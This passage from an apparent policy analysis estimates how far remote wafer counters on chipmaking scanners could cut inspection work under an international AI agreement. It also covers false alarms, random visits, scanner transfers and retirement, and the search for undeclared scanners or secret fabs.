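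With the service trip included, remote monitoring saves 1,200 staff days a year. That is the work of five or six people at 220 days each, which is small for a large inspectorate. The saving would be smaller if the agreement covered only the most advanced fabs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. At 20 sites, the same assumptions save 240 days a year, or about one person's work. Developing a secure wafer counter and persuading fabs to accept it would probably take far more work than that.

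There would be more sites to inspect if fabs with older immersion scanners were included or if chipmaking spread to more countries. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment only into places likely to comply with a future verification scheme, partly because a concentrated industry has fewer facilities to monitor. In the example, each additional fab adds 14 person-days of inspection, while remote monitoring with a service trip saves only four days on site. Limiting the number of fabs would therefore save much more inspection effort than fitting instruments to them, though governments are unlikely to choose where to allow fabs for that reason.

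### What would change the result

Each row below changes one input and keeps the yearly service trip.

| Change to the example | Days on site, before and after | Saving on site | Saving in travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 → 1,000 | 29% | 40% |
| Interim visits fall from 12 to 1, not from 4 to 1 | 3,000 → 1,000 | 67% | 77% |
| Inventory visit takes one day | 1,000 → 600 | 40% | 40% |
| Inventory visit takes ten days | 2,800 → 2,400 | 14% | 40% |
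| One false alarm per site per year needs a visit | 1,400 → 1,200 | 14% | 20% |
| Two false alarms per site per year need visits | 1,400 → 1,400 | None | None |
| Each scanner has a 2% chance per quarter of a data gap that needs a visit | 1,400 → 1,110 | 21% | 29% |
| The same chance is 10% | 1,400 → 1,391 | 1% | 1% |
| Random visits to 20% of sites each year | 1,400 → 1,040 | 26% | 36% |
| One random visit to every site each year | 1,400 → 1,200 | 14% | 20% |

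The starting schedule affects the savings most. If inspectors would otherwise come every month, the same instruments save more than twice as large a share of the work. Comparing remote monitoring with a demanding schedule that nobody would have paid for can therefore make it look efficient. If inspectors would have made only one interim visit a year, the data cannot replace any visits under these rules, and the service trip only adds work.

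The inventory visit takes longer at sites with more machines. If two inspectors can check ten scanners in three days, they need about ten days for 33. The instruments then save the same number of days from a larger total, so the percentage saved falls. If interim visits also take longer at a large fab, the percentage rises again, but technicians also need more time to service the extra instruments.

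False alarms are the most damaging of the likely faults. After counting the service trip, remote monitoring saves two trips per site a year, so two unexplained alarms a year would cancel the saving. A site with ten scanners and two devices on each would have two false alarms a year even if each device produced only one every ten years. The inspectorate would therefore need to explain most alarms remotely, perhaps by comparing the counter with the scanner's log and the pump data. A third sensor on each machine might help, but it would produce alarms of its own.

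Data gaps add up in the same way. If each scanner has a 2% chance of a gap per quarter, a site with ten scanners has an 18% chance of at least one. At 10% per scanner, the chance is 65%, and inspectors would still make about two of the three visits they had hoped to drop. The calculation assumes that every such gap needs its own trip. The inspectorate could accept some short gaps, or leave them until the next planned visit, if other records showed that the scanner was not running.

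Random visits can test whether the fab has tampered with the instruments. They need not add much effort, because the one remaining interim visit could take place at a random time. If the inspectorate also keeps a scheduled visit, visiting a fifth of the sites at random adds 40 person-days a year.

These problems would probably occur together. Suppose, without assuming anything extreme, that the inspectorate visits 20% of sites at random, half the sites have one false alarm a year, and each scanner has a 2% chance of a gap per quarter. The days on site then fall by 11%, from 1,400 to about 1,250, and travel falls by 15%.

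Installation would use up some of the early savings. If two people can fit and test instruments on two scanners a day, a site with ten scanners would take them five days. Across 100 sites, that is 1,000 person-days on site, plus 400 for travel. At the original net saving of 1,200 person-days a year, the inspectorate would recover this time in 14 months. In the combined case, which saves only about 450 person-days a year, recovery would take just over three years.

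Staff also have to review the data. At half an hour a week for each site, this would take about 325 working days a year and reduce the 450 days saved to 125. Software can review wafer counts much more easily than camera pictures, so it should be able to keep the review time low if staff do not have to investigate too many discrepancies.

Travel can also be reduced without instruments. Inspectors who live near several fabs would need few travel days, just as IAEA staff in Toronto need few to inspect some Canadian reactors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses using accredited third-party auditors to share the labour-intensive site checks under US export controls. Local auditors could do the same for scanners, though governments might doubt the independence of an auditor who worked for the same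 few fabs every year. Shorter journeys would eliminate most of the 2,000 travel days in the example, so remote monitoring would save much less.

A chipmaker might still prefer remote monitoring. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive clusters of AI chips. A similar rule for fabs could reduce the number of outsiders in the cleanroom, which may matter more to the chipmaker than an inspector's travel time.

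### Visits that would remain

Inspectors would have to identify each scanner in person before they could rely on its data. They would compare its serial number and main parts with the maker's records, attach a tag and seals, and confirm that the counter was in the right place. They could do some of this at the maker's factory, where one team could tag many new machines. But the maker takes a large scanner apart for shipping, so inspectors would still have to check it again after installation. For the thousands of scanners already in fabs, they would have to do all of this work on site.

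A scanner that changes hands needs a check at one or both ends of the journey. Export Compliance Daily's *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says* (2024) reports that the semiconductor expert Chris Miller expects governments to require GPS-like tracking on complex chipmaking tools, and that many companies already have some ability to do this. A tracker could show that a shipment had taken an unexpected route, but it shows only its own location, so inspectors would have to seal the scanner's main parts before departure and check the seals on arrival.

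If 2% of the 1,000 scanners in the example moved each year, and each move needed two one-day visits by two inspectors, moves would add 80 person-days a year. Inspectors would make these visits with or without remote monitoring, so both totals would rise by the same amount, and the on-site saving would fall from 29% to 27%.

**Major part changes.** A new light source or wafer stage can change how much a scanner produces, and the old part might help repair an undeclared machine. Most replacements would not need a visit if the seals, the counter and the maker's service record were consistent. Inspectors would need to visit when a part was both important and hard to trace, or when the scanner was open for so long that they could no longer trust their instruments.

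This depends on the maker still servicing the machine. If governments restricted ASML's work on the immersion scanners already in Chinese fabs, as the American Enterprise Institute recommends, inspectors would have to check more of the part changes themselves or accept the fab's own account of them.

Technicians would have to visit to service the instruments by replacing batteries, repairing counters and renewing damaged seals. One trip per site per year is a guess, because there is no published failure rate for such devices on scanners. Combining this trip with the inventory visit would not reduce the total number of travel days, since the technicians would travel as well as the inspectors. Training inspectors to do the simple repairs would save the separate trip.

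Kikuchi and colleagues list detecting tampering with monitoring devices among the reasons for random inspections at two other Japanese nuclear sites. Scanners would need random inspections for the same reason. If a fab bypassed its counter on 25 of 250 working days, and only a visit on one of those days could reveal it, one random visit a year would have only a 10% chance of finding the bypass. The chance would be higher if the tampering left a mark that inspectors could find later.

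Surprise visits also depend on local staff. Lee (2019), in *Implementation of IAEA's Unannounced Inspection at LWR in the ROK*, describes six trial inspections at South Korean reactors in 2015 and early 2016. In the first, the IAEA's inspector reached the agreed point in 1 hour 42 minutes, but the South Korean inspector took 6 hours 10 minutes. Under the procedure South Korea later adopted, the IAEA's inspector must wait for the national inspector before verifying anything. South Korea now posts inspectors to each site, which solves that problem but takes far more of the state's staff time than the visits themselves.

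Access procedures caused delays too. In 12 later inspections, the IAEA's inspectors took an average of 1 hour 41 minutes. The longest stage, from the operator's office to the agreed point, took 44 minutes, which Lee attributes mainly to unclear procedures at the plant. A fab would need to agree in advance who escorts inspectors, which equipment they can bring into the cleanroom and what they may look at. Otherwise, the delay could give the fab time to restore a bypassed counter.

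Inspectors would still have to visit the fab when the records disagreed and nobody could explain why. At Tokai, the IAEA must verify the inventory immediately if an instrument reading doesn't match a declaration. Schnellbach (2023), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, describes verifying spent fuel again after a discrepancy as a huge effort. An inspector could read a scanner's tag and check its seals within minutes, but would need records of production, purchases and shipments to work out what the scanner produced while the counter was off. The fab controls most of those records.

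**Retirement.** Somebody could still sell a disconnected scanner, restart it or use it for spare parts. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker proposes that inspectors watch the destruction of chips and chipmaking machines, with cameras running when nobody is there. He also suggests storing retired AI chips until they are obsolete, so that inspectors might not need to watch their destruction. Storage would work badly for scanners, because machines from the 1990s are still in use.

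It is easier to check remotely that a whole fab has closed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm a shutdown. These could show that the fab had stopped operating, but inspectors would still have to account for the scanners inside before the owner moved them elsewhere.

### Scanners that nobody declared

Suppose a fab has 12 scanners but declares only 10. Inspectors seal those 10, fit them with counters and receive accurate data every day. The data would be the same if the other two did not exist. Better encryption, more reliable links and more sensors on the declared machines would not change that, because the undeclared machines have no instruments.

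Data from declared scanners could still provide an indirect clue to a hidden one. If the fab ships 10,000 finished wafers and each needs 20 EUV exposures, its scanners must have made 200,000 exposures. If the counters recorded only 160,000, the gap might be due to a hidden scanner, a faulty counter or a mistake about the number of layers. The comparison works only if inspectors know how many wafers left the fab, and it can't reveal a hidden scanner used on undeclared wafers.

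Inspectors therefore need other methods, and most of them involve visits. To find a hidden scanner in a declared fab, Baker would track purchases and monitor what leaves and enters, in addition to searching the fab and checking its design. To find a secret fab, he suggests using satellite images, suppliers' sales records and inspections of suspicious places. He finds that in three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be secret nuclear sites, the investigation began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies.

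The supply chain could provide leads too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register of the tools and components needed to make advanced chips, so that regulators can trace them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work showing that trade data can expose attempts to evade export controls through hidden suppliers. An inspectorate could start by asking to see all 340 EUV scanners in ASML's document, including the decommissioned ones.

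A complete list of EUV scanners would be a strong barrier to covert chip production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that tracking such equipment would probably make it feasible to prevent covert production for years. Tracking works less well for older scanners because they are harder to trace. A country could also build its own scanners, which would not appear in any foreign company's sales records.

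Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if dangerous AI systems came to need less computing power, hidden data centres would become too hard to find before hidden fabs did, because fabs would still be larger. They propose stopping production at any fab whose chips an inspectorate could not track, which would give the owner a reason to let inspectors in.

The 1,400 person-days in the example do not include searches for undeclared scanners. If one search takes four inspectors two days, or eight person-days, the 400 days on site that remote monitoring saves after the service trip would be enough for 50 searches a year. The 150 days saved in the less favourable case would be enough for only 18. If the inspectorate spent all the saved time on searches, its total days on site would not fall, but its inspectors would be looking in places that no data link covers.
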